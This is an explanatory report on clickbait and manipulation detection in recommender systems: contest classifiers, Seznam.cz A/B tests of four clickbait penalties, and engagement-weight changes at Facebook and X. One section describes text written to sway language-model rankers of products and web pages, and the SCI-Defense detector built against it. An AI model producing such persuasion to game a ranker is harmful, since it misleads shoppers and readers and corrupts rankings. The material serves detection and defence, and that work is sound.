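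### Encoders, span tagging and language models

A fairly small neural network won the 2017 clickbait contest. It processed the words of a tweet in order and predicted the tweet's average grade. Its mean squared error was 0.033, compared with 0.0735 for a system that predicted the same average grade for every tweet. Its typical error was therefore about 0.18 (the square root of 0.033), which would shift a post's ranking score by 0.09 with a penalty weight of 0.5.

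When Potthast and Hagen classed tweets simply as clickbait or not, the winning classifier had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.65. It used only the tweet, although the organisers also supplied the linked article, so like Facebook's phrase-based classifier, it could not detect when a headline misrepresented its article. Some earlier studies had reported F1 scores of about 0.95 on other collections of headlines, but Potthast and Hagen warn that those collections had flaws.

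By 2020, most successful teams used encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. These networks have learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and they convert each word into numbers that reflect its context. Researchers fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples until they predict the annotators' labels.

To find the exact passages, many teams used span tagging, in which the model tags each word as B (the beginning of a passage), I (inside it) or O (outside it). In the bridge example, Ben's last passage is "pay with their lives", so each word in "our children will" is tagged O, "pay" is tagged B, and each word in "with their lives" is tagged I. An extra layer can discourage impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O. The winning team in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* combined several such models and reached an F1 of 0.52, with partial credit for overlapping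 passages. A baseline that picked passages at random scored 0.003.

Naming the technique in a passage that annotators had already marked was easier, with a best F1 of 0.64. A baseline that used only the passage's length scored 0.25. The overall winner's F1 varied greatly by technique. It was above 0.75 for loaded language, which is common and usually takes only a few words, but about 0.08 for a rare category that covered both appeals to popularity and comparisons to hated groups. A platform that uses such a detector would therefore penalise emotive words quite reliably but miss many faulty arguments.

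Some newer systems fine-tune large language models. *Hidden Persuasion* describes the entry by Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych that came second in identifying techniques in the UNLP 2025 contest. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, by training a small number of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Another classifier then used additional features and adjusted the threshold for flagging. The thresholds matter because Kyslyi and colleagues ranked entries by macro F1, which averages the score over all techniques and so gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. The team still used an encoder to find the manipulative passages.

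Developers can also skip the training by putting the codebook into a prompt and asking a language model to score each text. They can then change a definition by editing the prompt instead of labelling thousands of new examples. They still need labelled texts to find out how often the model is wrong.

### Text written for a language model

People can write text to sway a language model that rates or ranks it. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for such text on rankings of Amazon products and web pages. The detector's main component prompts a language model, GPT-4o mini, to score each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices, including appeals to authority and manufactured urgency. The prompt gives an ordinary factual use and a manipulative use of each device. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the scores behind each flag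 so sellers can appeal.

The detector caught 89.6% of one type of manipulated text and 96.2% of another, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. A general safety classifier caught almost none, because nothing in the texts was harmful in itself. The manipulated texts were also unusually long, and counting characters worked nearly as well as the detector until Yu and colleagues compared texts of similar length. The language model still separated those texts well, but the character count sometimes did little better than guessing.

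The detector did well on product listings, where it caught 98% and 100% of the two types. On web pages it caught only 50% and 77%, though the sample was small. It also missed most texts that gained rank without openly arguing for their item. When texts were scored five times with differently worded prompts, the decision stayed the same for only 72% of them. In the main test, the same model generated and judged the manipulated texts, which may have made detection easier, although a larger model from the same family reached similar decisions. One author lists an affiliation with TopCited.ai, which already uses the detector.

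Even a false-positive rate of 1.2% can be too high when manipulated listings are rare. In a shop with a million honest listings and 1,000 manipulated ones, the detector would flag about 12,000 honest listings and, at 90% recall, 900 manipulated ones.

### New sources, languages and formats

The drop from product listings to web pages is a reason to be cautious about contest scores in general, since many contests test detectors on material similar to the training data. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles, so the best scores don't measure how well the detectors would do on a new outlet. More than 80% of the articles in the original collection came from propagandistic outlets, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary feed with much less propaganda.

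Teams could also adapt to the contest itself, because before the final test they could submit unlimited attempts on a development set and see their scores. The team that led on the development set, with an F1 of 0.53, came 25th on the hidden test with 0.37, and the runner-up fell to 18th. Da San Martino and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the systems had learned peculiarities of the development set. This is proxy gaming without intent to deceive, since each team kept the changes that raised its development score, and some of these did not help on new articles.

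Labelling manipulation in a new language takes more than translating the codebook, because recognising slogans and insults requires local knowledge. Three of the nine languages in SemEval-2023 Task 3 appeared only in the test set, so the contest gave teams no training examples in them. According to Kyslyi and colleagues, the UNLP contest provided the first public benchmark for manipulation in Ukrainian social media, although people had been using Telegram channels for propaganda long before 2025.

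The collections are also old. The clickbait tweets date from December 2016 to April 2017 and the propaganda articles from mid-2017 to early 2019, so a detector's scores on them are weak evidence of how well it handles wording that publishers have adopted since.

The clickbait contest excluded tweets with videos but included those with pictures, which can matter a lot because a photograph sometimes supplies the fact that the text leaves out. At least two teams tried image features and dropped them. Three teams that used information from images finished eighth, twelfth and thirteenth out of 13. Current models are much better at reading images, so these results can't be used to judge what a modern detector could do. But text-only scores are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on feeds full of pictures and video.

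### From technique to manipulation

Suppose an engineer has found that the bridge in Ana and Ben's example is about to collapse, and the council has refused to close it. The sentence is then an honest and useful warning. The annotators would still have to mark its emotive language and appeal to fear, because they are instructed to label techniques, not the message.

Real examples in the propaganda codebook raise the same problem. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1", and slogans with a news report that quotes Donald Trump's tweet "BUILD THE WALL!" A recommender that penalised text with these labels would demote a health warning and treat a journalist who reports a slogan like a campaigner who spreads it.

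Such cases could be common. Loaded language and name calling made up just over half of the marked passages in the 2019 collection (3,841 of 7,485), and honest writers use both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are manipulative, and emotive language appears in 90 of those and in 270 of the 900 honest posts. A detector that found emotive language perfectly would flag 360 posts, of which only a quarter would be manipulative. Better technique detection cannot fix these errors, because they come from treating the technique as proof of manipulation.

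A broader definition of manipulation doesn't necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues note that one definition, based on bypassing people's rational deliberation, might wrongly count a harmless story that plays on emotions.

Missing manipulative text, the opposite error, is just as serious. The sentence "Three patients died within a week of taking the new drug" may be true, and it contains no insult, slogan or exaggeration. But if thousands of seriously ill people took the drug and more than three would have died anyway, the sentence wrongly suggests that the drug caused the deaths. Propaganda researchers call this kind of selective presentation card stacking. Da San Martino and colleagues left it out of their codebook because annotators would have had to compare the article with other sources, so a detector trained on their labels has no examples of it to learn from. The prompted model in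 *SCI-Defense* doesn't check whether claims are true either.

Readers seem to consider both wording and factual accuracy when they judge whether a text is propaganda. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), annotators' use of the label "propaganda" correlated most strongly with "fake news", "pejorative" and "exaggeration". A model can often detect a pejorative word from the text alone, but identifying fake news usually requires knowledge of the facts.

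This is less of a problem for clickbait when the penalty is for withholding information. A reader who has to click to learn what a headline is about has a reason to object, whether or not the author meant to manipulate anyone.

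## Four ways to put a clickbait score into a recommender: the Seznam.cz tests

A platform with a clickbait classifier still has to decide where in the recommender to use the classifier's score. It could subtract λm from the ranking score. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil et al., 2025) compares four other options in live A/B tests at Seznam.cz, whose content feed serves millions of people a day. The feed mixes news, entertainment, videos and podcasts from hundreds of professional publishers and thousands of other creators.

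All four methods used the same classifier, an encoder similar to BERT that Seznam had trained on a large labelled dataset. It computes the score m from the article's title alone.

Seznam's ranking model predicts the probability p that a user will click an item and the time T that the user will spend on it. The ranking score combines the two:

S = T^(p^0.8)

The unmodified feed therefore already accounted for reading time, but clickbait was still enough of a problem for Seznam to run these tests. *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation* (Florian, Drdák and colleagues, 2020) had earlier tested combinations of clicks and watch time on live traffic.

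### Multiplying the ranking score

The simplest method leaves the model alone and multiplies each item's finished score by a factor that falls as m rises:

f(m) = (1 − w) + w / (1 + (d / (1 − d))^(1 − 2(m − h) / (l − h)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The weight w sets the largest possible reduction. The steep part runs from h to l, and d sets how close the curve is to its upper and lower limits at those two points. Seznam used w = 0.6, h = 0.1, l = 0.5 and d = 0.03, which simplifies the formula to:

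f(m) = 0.4 + 0.6 / (1 + (0.03 / 0.97)^(1.5 − 5m))

| Clickbait score m | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The curve barely penalises titles with low scores, where a small difference in m probably means little. It penalises a title at 0.5 almost as much as one at 1. A publisher who tones down a title from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore gains almost nothing, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 more than doubles the item's ranking score.

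A factor of 0.4 is close to Facebook's practice of halving a post's score, but it has more effect here because Seznam's scores are probably much closer together. Suppose T is in seconds (the paper gives no unit) and two articles both have a predicted reading time of 60. An honest article with a click probability of 5% scores 1.45, and a clickbait article with 10% scores 1.91. Multiplying by 0.4 reduces the clickbait article's score to 0.77. The clickbait article would then need a click probability of about 24% to match the honest one.

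### A side network for the effect of clickbait

The second method is meant to keep the model from learning to rank clickbait highly. A click model usually calculates a number called a logit and converts it to a click probability, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Blahut and colleagues added a shallow tower, a very small side network that receives only the clickbait score. During training, the model adds the side network's output to the main network's logit. If clickbait titles attract more clicks than the rest of the item would explain, the side network can account for the extra clicks.

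When serving recommendations, the system sets the clickbait input to zero for every item, so the model estimates how likely the user would be to click if the title were not clickbait. For example, suppose the main network gives a clickbait article a logit of −3.0 and the side network adds 0.8. The total of −2.2 corresponds to a click probability of 10%. With the clickbait input at zero, the logit returns to −3.0 and the probability falls to 4.7%, so the article ranks below a non-clickbait article with a probability of 6%.

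The technique comes from YouTube, where *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) used it to correct for biases in user feedback. One is position bias, where people click on the top item partly because it is at the top. According to *Zhao 2019*, a reader's notes on the paper, the side network improved a standard measure of prediction quality by 0.24%.

Clickbait may be harder to separate out than position. A video's position carries little information about the video itself, but clickbait titles tend to come from certain publishers and cover certain topics. The main network can learn from those features that such items get clicks, and setting the clickbait input to zero does not undo this. The method also has no penalty weight, so Seznam could not make it stricter.

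### An auxiliary loss, and a sign that seems wrong

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how far the model's predictions are from what users did. An auxiliary loss adds another term to pursue a further aim. Blahut and colleagues used this one, with c in place of m:

L = log((1 − m) / m) × (2p − 1)

They give no derivation, but the formula has a natural interpretation. The odds that a title is not clickbait are (1 − m) / m. The logarithm turns these odds into a value r, which is positive for titles with m below 0.5 and negative for titles above it. When m is 0.1, r is log 9, or about 2.20, and when m is 0.9, r is −2.20. Now award r points if the user clicks and −r points if the user doesn't. The click has probability p, so the expected number of points is

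pr − (1 − p)r = r(2p − 1)

which is the formula above. A model that maximised these points would predict few clicks on clickbait and many on other titles. But training minimises a loss, so the formula as printed does the opposite:

| Title | L when p = 10% | L when p = 20% | Minimising L favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait (m = 0.9) | 1.76 | 1.32 | Predicting more clicks |
| Not clickbait (m = 0.1) | −1.76 | −1.32 | Predicting fewer clicks |

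A recommender trained this way would promote clickbait. Seznam's recommender showed much less of it, so the error is probably in the paper and not in the code. Turning the fraction upside down fixes the problem:

L = log(m / (1 − m)) × (2p − 1)

The corrected loss competes with the ordinary one, which pulls predictions towards users' real behaviour. Suppose users click on a clickbait article (m = 0.9) 10% of the time and an honest article (m = 0.1) 5% of the time. If the auxiliary loss has a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary loss is the standard one for predicting clicks, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts about 7.1% for the clickbait article and 8.4% for the honest one. The honest article now ranks higher if the predicted reading times are equal. But both predictions are inaccurate, because the method works by biasing click predictions against clickbait.

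This loss also promotes plain titles, whereas the multiplier only demotes clickbait. The loss has no upper limit. A title scored 0.99 gets about twice the push of one scored 0.9, so an overconfident classifier could distort the predictions a lot.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on change

Another weakness of the auxiliary loss is that the model needs user interactions to learn from, and an article that few people have seen provides little training data. Blahut and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose outputs that earn a high reward. Their approach was inspired by the methods developers use to fine-tune chatbots on human feedback.

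The system draws articles from the whole catalogue, including ones without any clicks. Training then involves three models:

- The actor is the recommender that Seznam wants to change.
- The critic learns to predict the reward, which is the auxiliary loss with its sign reversed.
- A frozen copy of the original recommender provides a reference point.

The actor's training loss is

w₁ × KL(frozen, actor) − w₂ × predicted reward

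where w₁ and w₂ are weights. Minimising it raises the predicted reward while keeping the actor close to the original model. Without the first term, the actor could earn the highest reward by predicting that nobody will ever click on clickbait and everybody will click on everything else. It would then forget what individual users like.

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match and grows faster and faster as they move apart. If the frozen model predicts a 10% chance of a click and the actor predicts 5%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the actor predicts 1%, it is about 0.14, seven times as much. The actor is therefore penalised far more for drastic corrections than for small ones.

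Because the critic learns from the auxiliary loss, the sign error carries over into the printed equations for this method too.

### What the tests found

Alongside the A/B tests, Seznam ran A/A tests, which compare identical versions to show how much the results vary by chance. The table gives changes relative to the unmodified system.

| | Multiplier | Side network | Auxiliary loss | Reinforcement learning |
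|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clickbait impressions | +32.9% | +3.3% | +47.5% | +55.0% |
| Light clickbait impressions | −20.1% | −3.4% | −35.9% | −37.3% |
| Heavy clickbait impressions | −77.9% | −12.1% | −81.4% | −43.5% |
| Click-through rate | −4.2% | +0.9% | −22.0% | −27.6% |
| Clicks | −2.9% | −0.6% | −14.7% | −14.6% |
| Time spent | −1.5% | +0.8% | +2.2% | −3.2% |
| Bounce rate | −3.3% | −0.3% | −13.1% | −6.1% |

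An impression is one showing of an item, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. The bounce rate is the share of clicks after which the user immediately leaves the article, so lower is better.

Blahut and colleagues prefer the multiplier, and the figures mostly support this choice. It removed nearly as much heavy clickbait as the auxiliary loss while reducing clicks by only a fifth as much. It is also easy to adjust and works with any ranking model.

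The auxiliary loss is harder to assess. Users clicked much less but spent slightly more time reading, so time per click rose by about 20%. They also bounced less often. A company that cares mainly about clicks would reject this version, but one that cares whether people read what they open might choose it. Facebook faced a similar decision with its "bad for the world" model and approved a version that didn't reduce sessions.

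Reinforcement learning did worse than the multiplier on heavy clickbait and lost five times as many clicks, but it cut light clickbait the most and reduced the bounce rate more than the multiplier did. Dividing the change in clicks by the change in click-through rate suggests that these users saw about 18% more items, though this is approximate because Seznam averaged its metrics over users. They may have scrolled further because they found less they wanted to open. Blahut and colleagues don't explain the poor result. The critic may have added errors by estimating a reward that engineers could have calculated directly from the formula.

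The side network had little effect on clickbait, but it barely reduced clicks and slightly increased time spent. Blahut and colleagues suggest combining it with the multiplier.

The tests compare four methods at one setting each, and three of the methods have adjustable strength. An auxiliary loss with a smaller weight would probably have lost fewer clicks and removed less clickbait. To show that the multiplier is the better method, Seznam would have to test each method at several strengths and compare the clicks lost for the same reduction in clickbait. Seznam chose its settings after many earlier experiments but has not published those results.

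### Measuring success with the same classifier

The same classifier set the penalty and sorted impressions into non-clickbait, light clickbait and heavy clickbait, so the 77.9% fall covers only titles that it recognises as heavy clickbait. If a user's feed used to contain 20 heavy clickbait titles and the classifier recognised 16 of them, the multiplier would reduce those 16 to about 3.5. The four it missed would get no penalty, and their number might rise to five as similar titles filled the vacant places. Heavy clickbait in the feed would then fall by 57%, although the measured fall would be 78%.

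Blahut and colleagues could have checked for this by asking people to label a sample of titles from each version of the feed, but they don't report doing so. They also don't report the classifier's error rates or the scores that separate light clickbait from heavy. Bounce rate and time spent don't depend on the classifier, so they provide some independent evidence. The bounce rate fell in all four tests, which fits with users opening fewer disappointing articles. But bounce rate is only loosely related to clickbait. Blahut and colleagues found that some clickbait titles lead to many bounces while others keep readers interested in the article, so the penalty also demotes some articles that people are glad to have opened.

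The results table has no confidence intervals, and the paper doesn't give the number of users or the length of the tests. The large changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the side network's changes of less than 1% might be. The table also doesn't give the original share of heavy clickbait, so we can't tell how much was left.

The paper also reports no response by publishers. A test that randomises users is badly suited to finding one, because publishers have little reason to change their titles while their other readers still see the old feed.

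### Separating the headline from the article

Some methods don't use a clickbait classifier. In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) used only clicks to estimate how much of an item's predicted appeal comes from what users see before they click, such as the headline. They called this approach counterfactual because it estimates what would happen if the item consisted only of its headline.

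Their model makes two predictions for each user and item. M is a score based on all the item's features, and H is a score based only on the headline. A function σ squeezes H into the range from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies M by σ(H) to predict clicks. To rank items, it then subtracts the headline's separate contribution:

corrected score = M × σ(H) − a × σ(H)

Here a is the user's average M over all items, which stands in for an item the model knows only by its headline. Suppose a is 0.4, a catchy article has an M of 0.5 and a σ(H) of 0.9, and a plain article has an M of 0.8 and a σ(H) of 0.5. Before the correction, the catchy article scores 0.45 and the plain one 0.40. The correction changes these scores to 0.09 and 0.20, so the plain article now ranks higher.

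The formula equals (M − a) × σ(H), so even with the correction, a catchy headline helps items that suit the user better than average and hurts only items that suit the user worse than average.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on past data from TikTok and a news site. They trained the model on clicks and then checked how well it found items that users had clicked and liked. On TikTok, a like meant giving a thumbs-up, saving the video or watching it to the end. On the news site, it meant staying for more than 30 seconds. The top 20 recommendations contained 6.8% of the test videos that users had liked, up from 6.4% with ordinary training. For news, the figure rose from 16.1% to 17.1%.

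Most of this improvement came from training the model with a separate headline prediction, which produced figures of 6.7% and 17.0% even without the subtraction. Ignoring headlines altogether made the recommendations slightly worse than ordinary training, since headlines also give people accurate information about what an article covers.

In another test, Wang and colleagues created fake items by giving well-liked articles the headlines of articles that had received few likes relative to their clicks. The corrected model usually ranked the fakes further below the originals than the ordinary model did. This is closer to a direct test of clickbait, but the mismatched headlines were chosen at random, whereas a skilled publisher would write a headline that fits the article just well enough.

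The approach needs no labelling and doesn't rely on a classifier to identify clickbait. However, it was tested offline, so the results cannot show how users would have reacted to the new rankings. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that items with attractive headlines were more likely to enter their test set, because people have to click on an item before they can like it.

### Using what happens after the click

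Several industrial systems from 2026 instead train or judge the recommender on what users do after they click. *HGenPush* (2026) tested this on push notifications at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Adding viewing signals to a version that learned only from clicks raised the share of videos that people watched to the end by 0.9% and the forwarding rate by 7.6%.

Kuaishou has also used a language model to write notifications. In a 14-day test covering about 150 million users, *PushDualGen* (2026) found only 0.43% more clicks than with the existing system, but the dislike rate fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. The share of clicks that led to effective viewing rose from 64.5% to 69.9%. More honest notifications would be expected to produce roughly this pattern, but the new system also chose the videos differently, so the wording may not be the cause.

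Such results are easy to overinterpret. *VCG* (2026) describes a four-week test of a video feed in an online shop. Views that reached the halfway point rose by 50%, while video starts rose by 8%, with a confidence interval for starts that includes zero. The paper concludes that its system counters clickbait, but it reports only starts and viewing progress. Better matching of videos to shoppers would produce the same figures even if no video had a misleading title.

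Other companies have announced measures without publishing comparable tests. In February 2026, Google (2026) said that an update to Discover, its article feed, would reduce sensational content and clickbait, but gave no figures and did not explain how. In April, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had cut payments to aggregator accounts that flooded the feed with stolen reposts and clickbait, according to El Español's *Elon Musk cambia las normas* (2026). Bier said X would not restrict the accounts' reach, so readers would see less clickbait only if those accounts responded to the lower payments by posting less of it.

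## Changing the engagement weights instead: angry reactions on Facebook, replies on X

A platform can also make manipulative posts less rewarding without identifying them. If these posts rank highly because they attract angry reactions or hostile replies, the platform can lower the weight of those actions in the ranking score. This requires no definition of manipulation or labelled examples, and it applies to every language and format at once. Facebook did this with emoji reactions between 2018 and 2020. In 2026 X changed how its feed treats replies, but it raised a weight instead.

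### Points for comments and angry faces

In January 2018 Facebook announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, described the internal point system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on the relationship between the two people.

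These weights favour posts that provoke a response. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and won't respond in any other way. The photo scores 0.10 points. If a provocative political post has a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of an angry reaction and a 1% chance of a long comment, it scores 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.37 points. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

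Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. It lowered the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, later to one and a half along with the other emoji, and to zero in September 2020. In 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Users' angry reactions therefore worked as a crude classifier for such posts, but Facebook used them to rank posts higher until 2020.

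After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This was better than the result of the first "bad for the world" experiment, which reduced sessions. But the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement, because Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time. It raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes, and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

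In the example above, setting the weight for anger to zero would only lower the political post's score from 0.37 to 0.32, which is still three times the photo's score. To put the photo first, Facebook would have to cut the weight of a long comment from 30 to below 8. That would also demote a post asking for advice on a sick dog, if people answer it at length.

Two experiments described by the economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, suggest how much a ranking system's settings can matter. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a nearly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site and seeing about 15% fewer political posts, so the ranked feed was apparently promoting politics at the time. In 2020 a chronological feed instead raised the political share of what users saw by 15%. The lower reaction weights may partly explain this reversal,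 but Facebook had changed much else in between, and 2020 was an election year.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Leaked documents show only part of what a platform's weights do. Outside researchers have instead compared the feed that X (then Twitter) produced with the feed people would have had without ranking. Earlier work, such as *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, had found that hostile posts about the other political side get more engagement, but the evidence was correlational. People might follow accounts that post hostile content.

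Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, controlled for this. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, keeping them out of view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets, mixed together in random order, on whether each was political, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side ("out-group animosity").

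An earlier version of the paper gives the shares for political tweets:

| | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed out-group animosity | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Twitter's ranking showed people angrier political tweets, and it added more tweets from political opponents than from allies. Immediately after reading the ranked tweets, people felt slightly worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings vary). A separate three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters.

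For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Across all topics, they slightly preferred tweets from Twitter's ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for politics at least, engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they want.

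A partisan reader may see hostility in an opponent's mild remark, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The study also compares an entire ranking system with no ranking, so we can't tell from it which of Twitter's weights promoted the angry tweets. It measured anger and hostility rather than manipulation, and though some of those tweets may have been manipulative, others were surely sincere.

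### Ranking by stated preference

If people don't want the political posts they engage with, a platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

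The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. This makes sense if a reader says "no" to a tweet that mocks her party and "yes" to one that mocks her opponents. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new one also didn't improve how readers felt about either side by a statistically significant amount.

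The researchers broke ties between tweets with the same stated preference by ranking those without out-group animosity first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. In the simulation, they already knew which tweets were hostile, but a platform would need a classifier to identify them. This version therefore loses the approach's main attraction, which is that it avoids classifiers.

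The simulation could only choose from about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, it might have found civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome. Few users on real platforms answer surveys, but platforms can train a model to predict the answers. Many do, according to a workshop of experts from seven platforms that Milli and colleagues cite. The experts agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve retention (how many users keep coming back).

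Survey answers are still a weak defence against manipulation. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". He adds that platforms test several wordings and choose the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and sensitive content, which leads to awkward questions such as "is this good for the world?" A platform that does this is making its own judgement about content but presenting it as its users' judgement.

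### Replies and clashing values

The study of X introduced at the start, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), looked more closely at which kinds of engagement cause problems. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and the posts of the accounts they followed.

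The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and hedonism. Participants said how important each value was to them, and a language model trained on human labels estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then checked which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the values the feed promotes with the reader's own. It is 1 if both sets of values are in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's selection from those accounts had a slight negative correlation of −0.15. This means For You tended to promote the posts that fitted a user's values least, even though the user had chosen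 all of the accounts.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Users liked and reposted what they agreed with, but replies did not follow this pattern. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts to argue with them, and that X's model counts these replies as interest and shows those users more posts of the same kind. In a second study the correlation for promoted posts was again about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

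Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but X weights them heavily. Epstein and colleagues cite code from 2023 in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. At that weight, replies would supply about two thirds of the total engagement score if all the other interactions were likes. In the August 2026 code, a reply counts as much as ten likes, which would lower the share to about 42%. Nobody outside the company knows what the weight was in autumn 2024, when the study took place.

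The evidence about replies is also much more limited than the reported sample of 715 suggests, because the analysis of users' own behaviour covers only 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were about 65, divided between two parties. The researchers say their explanation still needs a causal test.

The study covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) labelled values, not anger or intent, although the article called the promoted posts ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry. X most strongly promoted the values of following rules, security in society and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability. An earnest post praising tradition would count as misaligned for a reader who ranks tradition last, even though it manipulates no one.

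Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, who co-wrote the study, also worked on *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to rank feeds by values instead of engagement. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could become echo chambers, though he also guessed that many people care about seeing a diverse set of posts. Ranking by stated preference carries the same risk.

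### Fifteen times more for a friend's post

Nikita Bier responded to the study on X. He had stepped down as X's head of product on 5 August and stayed on as an adviser, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). Bier agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds. He wrote that in July X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which had reduced ragebait by roughly 90%.

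That figure is X's own claim, and there seem to be no independent data to check it against. In his post, as quoted by 404 Media, Bier does not define ragebait or explain how X counted it.

The boost could plausibly have some effect. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has a 2% chance of getting a reply from a particular user, and a friend's post has a 0.5% chance. With the reply weight of 5 from X's August code, replies add 0.10 to the stranger's score and 0.025 to the friend's. If the boost multiplies that weight by 15 for the friend's post, its score from replies rises to 0.375 and it moves ahead. The stranger's post still gets 0.10, so it drops only if enough friends' posts move above it. A user with few friends on X would notice little difference, and a friend who posts ragebait gets the boost too.

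The boost for friends' posts also doesn't directly address the mismatch Epstein and colleagues found, which was in how X chose among posts from accounts that people already followed. It would help with that only if friends' posts fit a user's values better than posts from the other accounts the user follows.

X appears to have made the change in mid-July, when Bier announced more visibility for posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. MediaPost's *X* (2026) described the change as a fix for a coding glitch. Bier said at the time that the reply section had felt like a battleground with strangers, according to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*. The gains he reported then were modest, at 3.15% for replies, 1.8% for original posts and 1.19% for the reach of small accounts. None of these figures measures whether the replies became friendlier.

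Some companies quickly tried to benefit from the new rules. Protos reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase posted "Like this post to put crypto twitter back on your feed" and received more than 4,000 likes. Facebook has demoted this kind of engagement bait since 2017. X's change did not concern likes, so it gave Coinbase no reason to stop asking for them.

### What X's code shows about its weights

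X is unusual in publishing some of these settings, although what it publishes has varied. The 2023 code consisted of many separate programs with hundreds of hand-designed features. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, lists some of the weights from that period, including about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. The +75 weight rewards authors for answering their critics, whether the exchange is friendly or hostile.

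In January 2026 X released a new system and said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A version from May predicts 19 types of engagement (dicemanorama, 2026). Typefully's *X algorithm open source* examined a release that omitted the exact weights, so readers could see that replies counted but not how much. X published the weights in August.

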